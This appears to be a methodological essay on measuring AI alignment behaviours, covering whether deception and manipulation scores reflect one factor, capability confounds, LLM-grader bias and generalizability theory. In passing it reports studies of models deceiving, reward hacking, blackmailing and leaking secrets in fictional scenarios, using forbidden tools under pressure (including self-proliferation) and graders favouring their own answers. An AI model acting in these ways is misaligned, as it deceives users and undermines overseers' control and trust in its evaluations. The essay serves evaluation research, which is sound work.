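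The highest correlation, 0.936, is between boundary erosion and a deception score from the Honesty group. Four of the five highest correlations are between behaviours in different groups. So the results don't support treating manipulation as a dimension separate from honesty either, at least as this benchmark measures them.

### Why an alpha of 0.978 adds nothing

Petrova and Burden also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978 and take it as a sign that the 37 behaviours reliably measure a common construct. Alpha estimates how reliable the total of several items is. For standardized scores, it follows the same formula as the reliability of a ranking based on several environments, with behaviours in place of environments:

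$$\alpha = \frac{37 \times 0.54}{1 + 36 \times 0.54} \approx 0.98$$

With 37 items, the formula returns a high value for almost any positive average correlation.

Suppose the benchmark measured two unrelated tendencies, one with 18 behaviours and the other with 19. If behaviours correlate at 0.80 within each set and at zero between sets, the average correlation is 0.39 and alpha is still 0.96.

The size of the first component adds little information beyond the average correlation. An average correlation of 0.54 among 37 scores means the first component must account for at least 55% of the variance, and it accounts for 60.2%. Petrova and Burden cite the "convergence of multiple indicators" in favour of a single factor, but three of these indicators (the average correlation, alpha and the first component) carry nearly the same information.

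The small second component is better evidence, because two large, clearly separate groups of behaviours would have produced a bigger one. But the random data that Petrova and Burden used for comparison gave first components worth up to about five behaviours, so with 24 models the analysis could easily have missed a distinct dimension shared by only three or four behaviours.

### What the design can't separate

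All 37 scores come from one grader and one process for building scenarios, so the results form only one same-method triangle of a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The 0.54 could come entirely from a general tendency, entirely from the shared method, or from any mixture of the two.

The usual halo effect is less of a concern here because each conversation gets only one score, so a lie in one conversation can't directly lower the score for emotional exploitation in another. But if the grader favours the way a model writes or declines requests, that model's scores rise on every behaviour. The scenarios could also make scores move together. In many of them, a model scores well by standing firm while a user pushes harder, so a general readiness to give in would lower dozens of differently named scores.

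To validate the grader, Petrova and Burden had five people rate each of 50 conversations. The average human score correlated at 0.84 with the grader's. The raters and the grader also marked which of the listed good behaviours and failures had occurred. Petrova and Burden measured agreement on these marks with F1, which combines the share of the grader's marks that most raters also made with the share of the raters' marks that the grader also made. A perfect F1 is 1. The grader scored 0.69 for good behaviours but only 0.11 for failures.

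People and the grader agreed about how badly a conversation went (0.84), but hardly at all about what went wrong (0.11). The first figure is reassuring for ranking models, but the second matters more for deciding whether two kinds of failure are distinct. The 0.11 comes from a small sample, and Petrova and Burden suggest that ambiguous criteria or the rating interface may partly explain it.

They also had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score about 450 conversations. The two models' scores correlated with Claude's at 0.77 and 0.72. With 37 behaviours and 24 models, there was only about half a conversation for each combination of model and behaviour, far too few to build a matrix with three graders.

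Petrova and Burden acknowledge another explanation that would remain even if grading were perfect. Developers may train against many kinds of bad behaviour at once, so that companies that invest more in safety do better on all of them. The published scores fit this explanation quite well. Differences between the nine companies account for about 85% of the variance in overall scores, compared with about 35% expected by chance. Testing a model trained against deception but not against emotional exploitation might show that the two can vary separately.

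### How much capability explains

More capable models may do better on every test. The usual check for this comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), whose title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress. The paper uses the first principal component of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks as a capability score, then computes its rank correlation with scores on each safety benchmark.

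Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with capability. The average correlation between capability benchmarks was 0.68, so these two measures looked much like additional capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.40 as low. With 26 models, this standard is loose because the 95% interval around 0.40 runs from about 0.01 to 0.68.

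Petrova and Burden ran a version of this check. For the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a summary measure of general capability, their alignment factor correlated with capability at 0.72. They conclude that capability explains about 52% of the variance (0.72 squared) and leaves nearly half unexplained. The unexplained part also includes noise and grader bias, so it isn't necessarily alignment.

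A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores $x$ and $y$ would be related among models of equal capability $c$:

$$r_{xy \cdot c} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xc}\,r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xc}^2)(1-r_{yc}^2)}}$$

Petrova and Burden don't report each behaviour's correlation with capability, but we can make a rough estimate. A typical behaviour correlates with the first component at about 0.78, the square root of 0.602. Multiplying by 0.72 gives a correlation with capability of about 0.56. For two typical behaviours, the formula then gives:

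$$\frac{0.54 - 0.56^2}{1 - 0.56^2} \approx 0.33$$

So capability might account for about 0.21 of the 0.54, leaving 0.33. This estimate assumes that behaviours are related to capability only through the first component, that the relationships are linear, that the 19 models are representative of all 24, and that the index measures capability perfectly. If a fifth of the variance in the index is noise, the remainder drops to about 0.25. The uncertainty in the 0.72 matters even more. Its 95% interval is about 0.39 to 0.88, so the remainder could be between 0.13 and 0.49.

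Capability explains less of the overlap among the eight manipulation behaviours. Under the same assumptions, controlling for capability lowers their average correlation from about 0.80 to about 0.65. Other factors, which could include a real tendency, shared training or the grader, appear to link the behaviours more strongly than capability does.

### When to remove capability

Removing capability makes sense when it affects the score for reasons unrelated to the construct. A weak model might help with the pitch for the failing business because it missed the $90 loss. Its low score would reflect poor arithmetic rather than a willingness to mislead investors.

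It's better to deal with this problem in the evaluation's design than in the statistics. MASK, for example, compares a model's claims with its own beliefs, so a model that is merely wrong doesn't count as lying.

For other constructs, capability is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. Changing someone's mind takes skill, and so does keeping a deception consistent over a long conversation. An efficacy score adjusted for capability would show whether a model is more persuasive than others of similar ability. That could interest a researcher, but a company worried about harm to users needs to know how persuasive the model actually is.

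Capability can also be a proxy for safety training, because newer models tend to be more capable and their developers may have trained them more thoroughly for safety. Controlling for capability would then remove some of the real improvement in behaviour.

Adjusting for capability can even raise the correlation between two dimensions. Suppose deception scores correlate with capability at 0.50, while emotional pressure scores correlate with it at −0.50 because weaker models use cruder tactics. If the two scores correlate with each other at 0.20, the partial correlation is (0.20 + 0.25)/0.75, or 0.60. An evaluator should report both correlations, since the raw one describes the models as they are and the partial one describes how the scores relate among equally capable models.

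### A weaker pattern across 33 evaluations

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) looked for a general factor without relying on a single grader or set of scenarios. They compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 existing alignment evaluations, which cover topics from deception to health advice.

The average rank correlation was 0.107, which is low but above chance. Randomly shuffling the scores gave averages between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95% of trials. The first component accounted for 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% for shuffled scores. Controlling for capability, measured with tests of science, mathematics and programming, lowered the average correlation to 0.063 but left the first component's share nearly unchanged at 28.8%.

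An average correlation of 0.107 across 33 evaluations would still give an alpha of about 0.80, which many researchers would accept as good evidence of a reliable scale.

The shared grader and scenarios in Petrova and Burden's study may explain only part of the gap between 0.54 and 0.107. Models from one company probably differ less from one another, which also lowers correlations. This would explain the whole gap if the OpenAI models varied only about a tenth as much on the general factor as Petrova and Burden's 24 models do. That is plausible, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini appear in both studies, and Petrova and Burden scored them close together near the top of the range, at 4.53 and 4.28. The 33 evaluations also cover a wider variety of behaviour, which may contribute to the gap. The comparison therefore suggests that method variance matters, but we can't use it to estimate how much.

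Evaluations of the same construct didn't always correlate strongly. Two tests of sycophancy did, as did two tests of whether models recognize that they lack the information to answer, but two tests of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) did not. An evaluator who used the two reward hacking tests to represent different dimensions might wrongly conclude that the dimensions were distinct.

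Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran an experiment, and its results are harder to explain away than a correlation. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model beat a baseline trained with the same amount of computing power on 44 of 53 other evaluations, significantly so on 30. Another model trained this way only on health conversations still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health.

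This shows that some behaviours respond to the same training, but they could still be separate dimensions, just as strength and endurance are different even though exercise improves both. Part of the improvement came from caution, as refusals on the alignment evaluations rose from 13.2% to 23.9%.

When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only conversations in which neither model refused, the score for avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance rose from 0.874 to 1.000, while the score for avoiding deception in the model's written reasoning barely changed, from 0.613 to 0.610. A change that affects one behaviour and not another is good evidence that they differ, though this result comes from one training run and the researchers weren't testing whether the behaviours were distinct.

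### High correlations without a language-model grader

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is designed to separate propensity from capability. An agent is given a permitted tool and a forbidden one for completing its task. The permitted tool always fails, and messages put increasing pressure on the agent to finish. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool. Since both tools are easy to use, the choice should depend little on skill.

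Sehwag and colleagues conclude that propensity is largely decoupled from capability. Across 12 models, they report a correlation of about 0.10 with ratings from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), but they describe it in one place as a correlation with propensity and in another as a correlation with safety, so its direction is unclear. The sample is also small enough that the 95% interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.64.

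Their data allow a better test of distinctness than the one they ran. The scenarios cover biosecurity, chemical security, cybersecurity and self-proliferation (attempts by an agent to copy itself or gain resources). Every model faced each of these four domains twice, once with a harmful-sounding name for the forbidden tool and once with a harmless-sounding one. If we treat the domains as dimensions and the names as methods, the published scores form a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The table gives averages calculated from those scores.

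| Comparison across the 12 models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Different domains, harmful names for both | 0.96 |
| Same domain, different kinds of name | 0.91 |
| Different domains, different kinds of name | 0.87 |

The domains fail Campbell and Fiske's demanding comparison because scores correlate more strongly between different domains with the same kind of name (0.96) than within one domain with different kinds of names (0.91). Sharing a domain adds only about 0.04 to the correlation.

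The models rank in nearly the same order in every domain, so four domain scores give little more information about how the models differ than one would. Sehwag and colleagues nevertheless describe safety weaknesses as highly domain-specific. The averages do differ, with models using the forbidden tool in 34% of biosecurity scenarios and 56% of cybersecurity ones, but that only shows that one set of scenarios elicits more misbehaviour.

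The high correlations could come from the set-up that the domains share. In every domain, the permitted tool keeps failing and the messages keep coming, so the scores may mainly reflect how a model reacts to that situation. Renaming the tool changes the method too little to rule this out. A second method would have to tempt the agent in some other way. A grader's preferences can't explain the correlations, because no language model grades these runs.

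### A capability correlation that changed with the models

A correlation with capability also depends on which models are in the sample. The audit *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) compared models' capability with how often they avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. It measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, two tests that mostly cover academic knowledge.

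Among 21 models the rank correlation was −0.45, so more capable models tended to behave worse. When Wang and colleagues added 19 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, and among the new models alone it was 0.07.

Both intervals include zero, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.25 to 0.78, so the data don't show that newer models follow a different pattern. The sample of 21 models was also too small to establish a relationship with capability.

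Wang and colleagues also compared models from the same company. More capable models behaved better at Anthropic (0.71) and OpenAI (0.59) but worse at Qwen (−0.90) and Mistral (−1.00). Each figure is based on only four to eight models, so the exact values are unreliable. But if the direction does differ between companies, subtracting a single capability effect from every model's score will adjust some scores in the wrong direction.

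The same audit found more encouraging evidence from AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model answers harmful requests. After adjusting for capability, the audit found that models' safety scores on the two correlated at 0.72 across 19 models. AgentHarm scores correlated at only 0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks.

As one would hope, the two tests of harmful compliance agree with each other much better than with a test of something else. This result is tentative because OpenAI models graded both AgentHarm and StrongREJECT, and when Wang and colleagues resampled whole companies, the interval for the difference between the two correlations reached zero.

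### Testing two dimensions for distinctness

An evaluator who wants to report deception and emotional pressure as separate dimensions can test them as follows.

1. Describe a conversation that should score high on deception and low on emotional pressure, and one that should do the reverse. If graders can't tell these two apart, no correlation will rescue the distinction.
2. Measure both dimensions with at least two methods that differ substantially, such as a language-model grader and a fixed rule, or two kinds of scenario. Use separate conversations for each dimension where possible, so that one bad conversation can't lower both scores.
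3. Run everything twice to estimate reliability, and check that scores on both dimensions vary enough between models. A dimension on which every model does well can't pass or fail.
4. Check that each dimension correlates more highly with itself across methods than with the other dimension, as Campbell and Fiske require.
5. Estimate the correlation between the two dimensions after correcting for unreliability, and look at the upper end of its 95% interval. Rönkkö and Cho see no evidence of a problem if this is below 0.8. With perfectly reliable scores and independent models, an estimate of 0.60 meets that standard with 27 models, but an estimate of 0.70 needs 75.
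6. Repeat the analysis with capability removed, using more than one measure of capability. Report the raw and adjusted results together, and check whether the relationship with capability has the same direction within each company.
7. Change something that should affect only one dimension. For example, an instruction to state only true facts should reduce deception but leave guilt trips mostly alone. If both scores fall by the same amount, they probably share a cause or a method.

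Dimensions that pass the fourth and fifth steps should be scored separately. If the correlation between two dimensions stays above 0.9 across different methods, one combined score is usually enough for comparing models, although an experiment that makes their scores diverge would be a good reason to keep both.

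## Checking how much of the score comes from the grader

Two graders can report nearly the same rate of deception and still disagree about which conversations were deceptive. In *ASSERT* (2026), three language models graded the same 120 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 20% of them as deceptive, GPT-5.5 flagged 18%, and Grok 4.3 flagged 5%. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both flagged only 10 of the 36 transcripts that at least one of them flagged.

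Claude and GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict on 78% of the transcripts, but both passed most of them, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is only about 0.30 when calculated from the published counts (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

### Severity and favouritism

Graders differ in how harshly they score overall (their severity). Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient grader's average score was 219 points higher than the most severe grader's. Yet every grader's scores correlated with human scores at between .47 and .56, because adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation.

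The next table shows invented deception rates for three models.

| Model | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 35% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 45% | 20% |
| C | 40% | 55% | 40% |

Grader 2 is 15 points harsher than grader 1 on every model, so the ranking stays the same. But if a company restricts any model that deceives more than half the time, it would restrict model C under grader 2 and not under grader 1. Grader 3 has the same average severity as grader 1, but it reverses the order of models A and B. This is a model-by-grader interaction, which could arise because the grader scores models from its own family more leniently or one model's writing style more harshly.

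Some comparisons hold when the grader changes. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* re-graded stored runs from three models with other graders. The measured levels of lying changed, but agents still lied more when instructed to than when they only had an incentive.

A grader's severity affects rankings when different models get different graders. In Sunkavalli's study, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the grader lowered the average essay score by 133 points. A developer who upgraded the grader between two model releases could mistake a shift like this for a change in the model's honesty. Re-grading the old model's transcripts with the new grader avoids the problem.

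### Telling halo from true overlap

Halo affects the dimensions instead of the models, and an evaluator has to separate it from any real overlap between the behaviours.

Sunkavalli's graders gave each essay five sub-scores, whose correlations with one another ranged from .48 to .79. Much of this correlation is real, since good writers tend to be good at most things. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a model that predicts each sub-score from the essay's overall quality, the grader's severity and the difficulty of the skill, then correlated the parts of the sub-scores that the model didn't explain. These correlations averaged .26 and ranged from .15 to .49 across graders.

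If all the graders share an impression of an essay, this method counts it as the essay's quality, so it doesn't appear in the leftovers. That may be why the results for human raters depended so much on the analysis. The same people had leftover correlations of .00 to .26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone and .36 to .59 when Sunkavalli analysed them with the language models. In the joint analysis, no language model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater.

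Sunkavalli's experiment gives clearer evidence. When six of the models scored each skill in a separate call, the median leftover correlation fell from .31 to .16. The essays were the same, so the true overlap between skills can't have changed, and the drop must come from how the models scored them. Separate calls may still leave some halo, because a grader can form the same general impression each time it reads the text.

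Evaluators can also compare a grader's pattern of correlations with that of experts. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) did this for summaries scored on four criteria. Experts' scores for coherence correlated with their scores for relevance (0.52), and consistency correlated with fluency (0.43), but the other four pairs had slightly negative correlations. Crowd workers gave nearly the same score on all four criteria. The two language-model graders had about the same average correlation between criteria as the experts but grouped the criteria differently, which an evaluator who compared only the averages would have missed.

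A grader can also make two dimensions look more distinct than they are. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), the grader, GPT-4.1 Mini, sometimes marked responses as pure fabrication when they also left out important facts. Treating fabrication and omission as alternatives lowers the correlation between them, so a low correlation from a single grader is no more trustworthy than a high one.

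The most direct test is to edit the transcripts. An evaluator could take conversations with no manipulation, insert a calmly stated lie into each, and have the grader score both versions for emotional pressure. If the pressure score rises, the lie caused the rise, and true overlap between the behaviours can't explain it.

### Criteria that collapse into one

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examines Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. The benchmark measures general chat quality, but its scoring resembles that of many manipulation evaluations. In one pass, a language model compares two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gives an overall verdict.

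The rank correlations between criteria, averaged over four graders, exceeded 0.93 for most pairs, even though the graders were instructed not to mix criteria. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the graders can't meaningfully tell the criteria apart.

That is plausible, but some of the overlap is probably real. The tested models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny 2022 model, to GPT-4. A model that can barely write a coherent paragraph will score poorly on correctness, completeness and style. When the researchers had graders score criteria one at a time, the absolute scores changed a lot but the models' rankings hardly did. They take this as evidence that the problem doesn't come from scoring everything at once. But both true overlap and a general preference that the grader applies to every criterion would give the same result.

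Feuer and colleagues also propose two summary measures. Schematic adherence is the share of variance in the overall verdict $o_i$ that the criterion scores $f_{ij}$ explain in a regression:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

A second version of the fit adds squares and products of the scores, and adherence comes from whichever version explains more of the variation in the grader's verdicts. Adherence was 74% for GPT-4o-mini but about 10% to 13% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, so that grader's own criterion scores did not explain most of the variation in its verdicts.

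Low adherence is a good warning sign, but high adherence doesn't rule out a halo effect. If the grader's overall impression determines both the criterion scores and the verdict, the scores will predict the verdict perfectly.

The other measure, psychometric validity, averages three quantities:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\bar\alpha + \overline{\text{CLR}} + 1 - \overline{\text{HTMT}}\right)$$

Here $\bar\alpha$ is the average Cronbach's alpha of the criteria, with questions as the items. CLR is the cross-loading ratio, which compares how strongly each criterion relates to its own factor and to the other factors, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. HTMT is the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, the correlation between criteria corrected for unreliability.

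Averaging these quantities hides whether the criteria are noisy or nearly identical. For example, if CLR is 0.27, $R$ is 0.42 whether alpha and HTMT are both 0.95 (reliable but nearly identical criteria) or both 0.60 (noisy but fairly distinct criteria). An evaluator should therefore report the components separately.

Alpha alone gives little information about the grader. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 180 short answers against ten-point checklists. A version of alpha for yes-or-no marks was 0.5223 for Claude's marks and 0.5231 for error-free marks. In simulations that held Claude's error rate fixed, changing how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Measuring the grader's contribution requires either correct labels or some variation in the grader.

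### Splitting the variance by source

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits the variance of scores by source. The object of measurement is whatever the scores are supposed to distinguish. Everything else that varies, such as the scenarios and the graders, is a facet.

If the purpose is to rank models, the model is the object. When every grader scores every model on every item, the score of model $m$ on item $i$ from grader $g$ is:

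$$X_{mig} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_i + \nu_g + \nu_{mi} + \nu_{mg} + \nu_{ig} + \nu_{mig,e}$$

$\mu$ is the overall average, and each $\nu$ is a deviation with its own variance. The variances in the table are invented for a deception score and add up to 100.

| Component | Variance | What it could represent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 20 | Some models deceive more than others |
| Item | 15 | Some scenarios draw more deception from every model |
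| Grader | 15 | Some graders are harsher on every model |
| Model by item | 15 | One model lies mostly when selling |
| Model by grader | 5 | One grader favours a particular model |
| Item by grader | 5 | One grader is strict about medical omissions |
| Remainder | 25 | The three-way interaction and random error |

Only components that involve the model can change the ranking. With $n_i$ items and $n_g$ graders, the error variance for rankings and the resulting reliability are:

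$$\sigma^2_{\text{rank}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mg}}{n_g} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mig,e}}{n_i n_g}, \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{\text{rank}}}$$

With 50 items and one grader, the error is 15/50 + 5 + 25/50 = 5.8, so the reliability is 20/25.8, or 0.78. If the evaluator compares scores with a threshold, the grader's severity matters too. The error then also includes $\sigma^2_i/n_i$, $\sigma^2_g/n_g$ and $\sigma^2_{ig}/(n_i n_g)$, and the reliability falls to 0.49.

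| Graders | Items | Grader calls per model | Reliability of ranking | Reliability of level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

Using ten times as many items barely improves the reliability of the ranking, because the model-by-grader variance of 5 is divided only by the number of graders. With one grader, reliability cannot exceed 20/(20 + 5), or 0.80. Splitting the original 50 calls between two graders improves reliability more than adding 450 calls to one grader.

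If the grading prompt also varies, it becomes another facet with its own severity and interactions. Averaging scores over prompts divides the model-by-prompt variance by the number of prompts. In the invented two-grader matrix, the 35% of variance attributed to the grader is a model-by-grader interaction that all three dimensions share.

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured how reliably chat benchmark scores can distinguish between the tested systems. Nine graders scored 42 systems (14 models under three prompts each). On items from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions, the reliability of a single grader's scores couldn't exceed 0.60, however many items it scored. Reaching 0.80 with 30 items would take 25 graders. Excluding a deliberately weak grader, an outdated one and a near-duplicate raised the single-grader ceiling to 0.80 and reduced the number of graders needed from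 25 to five. A reliability figure therefore depends on which graders the evaluator considers acceptable.

Reliability also depends on whether the graders are a sample or the whole set of interest. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings of learners' written requests. With three graders and four prompts, reliability was .93 if the scores had to generalize to other capable graders, and .98 if they only had to represent those three. To claim that a model is deceptive, an evaluator has to rely on the lower figure, because the higher one supports only the claim that these three graders would consistently call it deceptive.

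### Two decompositions with different objects

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, April 2026) breaks down the variance in scores from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers hazards such as hate speech and self-harm. Three graders judged 141 responses from four models. Differences in grader severity accounted for 43.8% of the variance, the interaction between item and grader for 16.7%, and the interaction between grader and prompt wording for 12.4%.

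These are shares of the uncertainty in the average safety rating across all 141 responses, not in the differences between models. An "item" here is a prompt together with one model's response, so the analysis has no separate term for a grader that favours a particular model. The 43.8% suggests that the average rating would change with other graders, but it doesn't show whether the models' ranking would.

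The shares also depend on how many responses are averaged. Messing's formula divides the item-by-grader variance by the number of items, but not the variance in grader severity. Without that division, the item-by-grader variance is roughly 50 times the severity variance. For someone deciding whether a single response is safe, disagreement about that response therefore matters far more than graders' general severity.

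*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, March 2026) instead analyzed the average score of one model at a time. Five models answered the 80 MT-Bench questions and graded one another's answers and their own. They did the same with MindEval, which simulates 50 mental health conversations. On MT-Bench with a single grader, the choice of grader accounted for more than 94% of the variance in each model's average score.

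That figure is high partly because averaging over 80 questions removes most of the other noise. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the grader accounts for about 97% of the variance in the average but only 26% of the variance in a single answer's score. Because the analysis treats each model separately, the grader's share combines the grader's general severity with any favouritism towards that model.

A further analysis of the published average scores can separate the two. In the next table, the model is the object of measurement, and the only data are the five-by-five grids of averages.

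| | MT-Bench | MindEval |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between models | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Grader severity | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Model-by-grader interaction | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Reliability of ranking with one grader | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Graders needed for a reliability of 0.80 | 3 | 2 |

With only five models and five graders, these estimates are rough. But only about half of the grader-related variance on MT-Bench can change the ranking, so for comparing models, the grader matters a good deal less than "94%" suggests.

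In all ten cases, the grader scored its own answers higher than its average score and its severity as a grader would predict. The largest gap was for Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench, at 1.15 points out of 10. But Qwen gave all five models between 7.87 and 8.02, so it may have been unable to tell good answers from bad ones. Claude on MindEval is a more convincing case. It scored its own answers 1.45 points above GPT-5.2's on a five-point scale, while the other graders put the difference between −0.18 and 0.77. Claude may favour its own style, or it may grade by the same idea of good therapy that it follows when answering. We would need human ratings to tell which.

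Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the graders to address this. Each response gets one grader, as in an ordinary evaluation, but the graders take turns, so all of them contribute equally to every model's average. In simulations with five grader calls per question, a single grader ranked the wrong model first 51% of the time, compared with 20% for rotation. With 50 calls, the single grader was still wrong about half the time, while rotation was wrong 0.2% of the time.

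The ranking counted as correct in this test comes from the average of the same five graders, so the test doesn't show that rotation produces the true ranking. The top three models' averages were also within 0.14 points of one another, so small differences in scoring could easily change their order. Rotation is still an easy improvement, but it can't replace a crossed pilot study, because a transcript scored by only one grader provides no evidence of whether graders disagree.

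### Errors that graders share

Averaging over graders removes only the errors that they don't share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities rather than text. On all seven sets of responses with graded scales, the automated graders agreed more with one another than with human labels. On the errors that Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent.

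Some of these "errors" may reflect the human raters' unwritten conventions. Even so, the panel clearly provides fewer independent judgments than it has graders. Generalizability theory can't detect this problem. If every grader marks a model as evasive because it writes long answers, the formula counts that as real variance between models. Anand found that graders from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as graders from the same family, so a panel from one company will look more reliable than it is.

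Human labels can reveal shared errors, but evaluators need them for every dimension. Kran and colleagues compared each DarkBench grader with human labels and found that agreement, measured by kappa, varied widely by pattern.

| Pattern | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful generation | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Anthropomorphization | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| User retention | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
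| Sycophancy | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Sneaking | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Brand bias | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

The overall values look respectable for all three graders, at 0.70 to 0.75, which makes it easy to miss the weak results for sneaking and brand bias. Gemini agreed with people about sycophancy in 89% of cases, but its kappa was only 0.27 because sycophancy was rare.

Manipulation seems to be harder to grade than some other behaviours. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), a simulation in which language-model agents try to mislead others as they travel around New York, three graders agreed fairly well on how goal-directed an agent was (kappas of 0.62 to 0.76). They agreed much less on how susceptible it was to manipulation, because a harmful suggestion can look like an ordinary detour. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found that agreement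 depended on the criterion, and warned that adding graders doesn't by itself make scores reliable.

The choice of grader can matter very little when the criteria determine the score. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested graders on exam answers with a detailed marking scheme and found that the choice of grader contributed only 0.2% of score variance. Without the scheme, the graders' scores diverged. A list of the facts the user needs could similarly limit the grader's effect on scores for omission, but an equally complete scheme for emotional pressure seems harder to write.

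### Measuring the grader's share

An evaluator can run a pilot study before paying for the full evaluation.

1. Write criteria for each dimension that say what counts and what doesn't, including whether one sentence can count towards two dimensions.
2. Choose at least two graders from different companies, preferably not the companies whose models are being tested. Have each one score every dimension on the same transcripts.
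3. Use a separate call for each dimension. On a subset, also score all the dimensions in one call. If the correlations between dimensions are higher there, the difference estimates the halo that comes from joint scoring.
4. Randomise the order of transcripts and answer options. If the grader compares two responses, run both orders. In Anand's data, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first.
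5. Repeat some calls to estimate random error, and check that the repeats are real. In Anand's study, the software initially returned a stored copy of the earlier answer for 99.8% of repeated calls, which made the graders look perfectly consistent.
6. Have people label a sample for each dimension, with enough positive cases to calculate a useful kappa. Agreement on overall quality isn't enough, as Petrova and Burden's validation of their grader showed.
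7. Estimate the variance components separately for each dimension, then calculate how many graders and items are needed. For a ranking reliability of 0.80, the error can be at most a quarter of the variance between models, which gives:

$$n_g \ge \frac{\sigma^2_{mg} + \sigma^2_{mig,e}/n_i}{\sigma^2_m/4 - \sigma^2_{mi}/n_i}$$

With the invented variances and 50 items, this is 5.5/4.7, or 1.17, so the evaluator needs two graders. If the denominator is zero or negative, the evaluator needs more items, because no number of graders would be enough.

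If the scores will be compared with a threshold, the evaluator should also correct each grader's severity against human labels, though a single correction can fix a grader's average without fixing its judgment of individual cases. In Sunkavalli's study, the harshest of the cheaper graders wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a pass mark of 600. Correcting its average with 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10%, but the grader then wrongly passed 16%.

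For the full evaluation, the evaluator can rotate the graders to save money. Having different graders score different dimensions of the same transcript also helps, because one grader's impression of the conversation then can't raise both the deception score and the pressure score.

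## Checking how much comes from prompt wording and answer format

Instructions about answer format can distort a score in ways that a better grader can't fix. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave models the bAbI reasoning puzzles and told them to reply with a single word. But 52 of the 1,000 puzzles asked for a two-step route, such as west and then north, so a model that followed the instruction couldn't answer them correctly. Of the 53 models, 47 scored zero on all 52.

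The researchers caught the problem because three of their models also appear in HELM, an earlier large benchmark study, and the two studies ranked those models differently on bAbI. Evaluators of manipulation rarely have an established ranking to compare with, so they have to look for such effects deliberately.

### Benchmarks that share a label

Desai and colleagues examined whether benchmarks with the same stated purpose rank models alike. They collected scores on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48. They dropped bAbI and three others because of similar format problems, and another four because the best model barely beat the median one.

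To decide which benchmarks have the same purpose, they took a short phrase from the paper that introduced each one and grouped similar phrases under a shared label. If HELM had already categorized a benchmark, they used HELM's category. This produced four capability concepts, such as reasoning, and seven safety concepts, such as refusal and bias. For example, they gave the label "safety detection" to both a benchmark described with the phrase "safety discrimination capabilities" and one described as a "content safety dataset".

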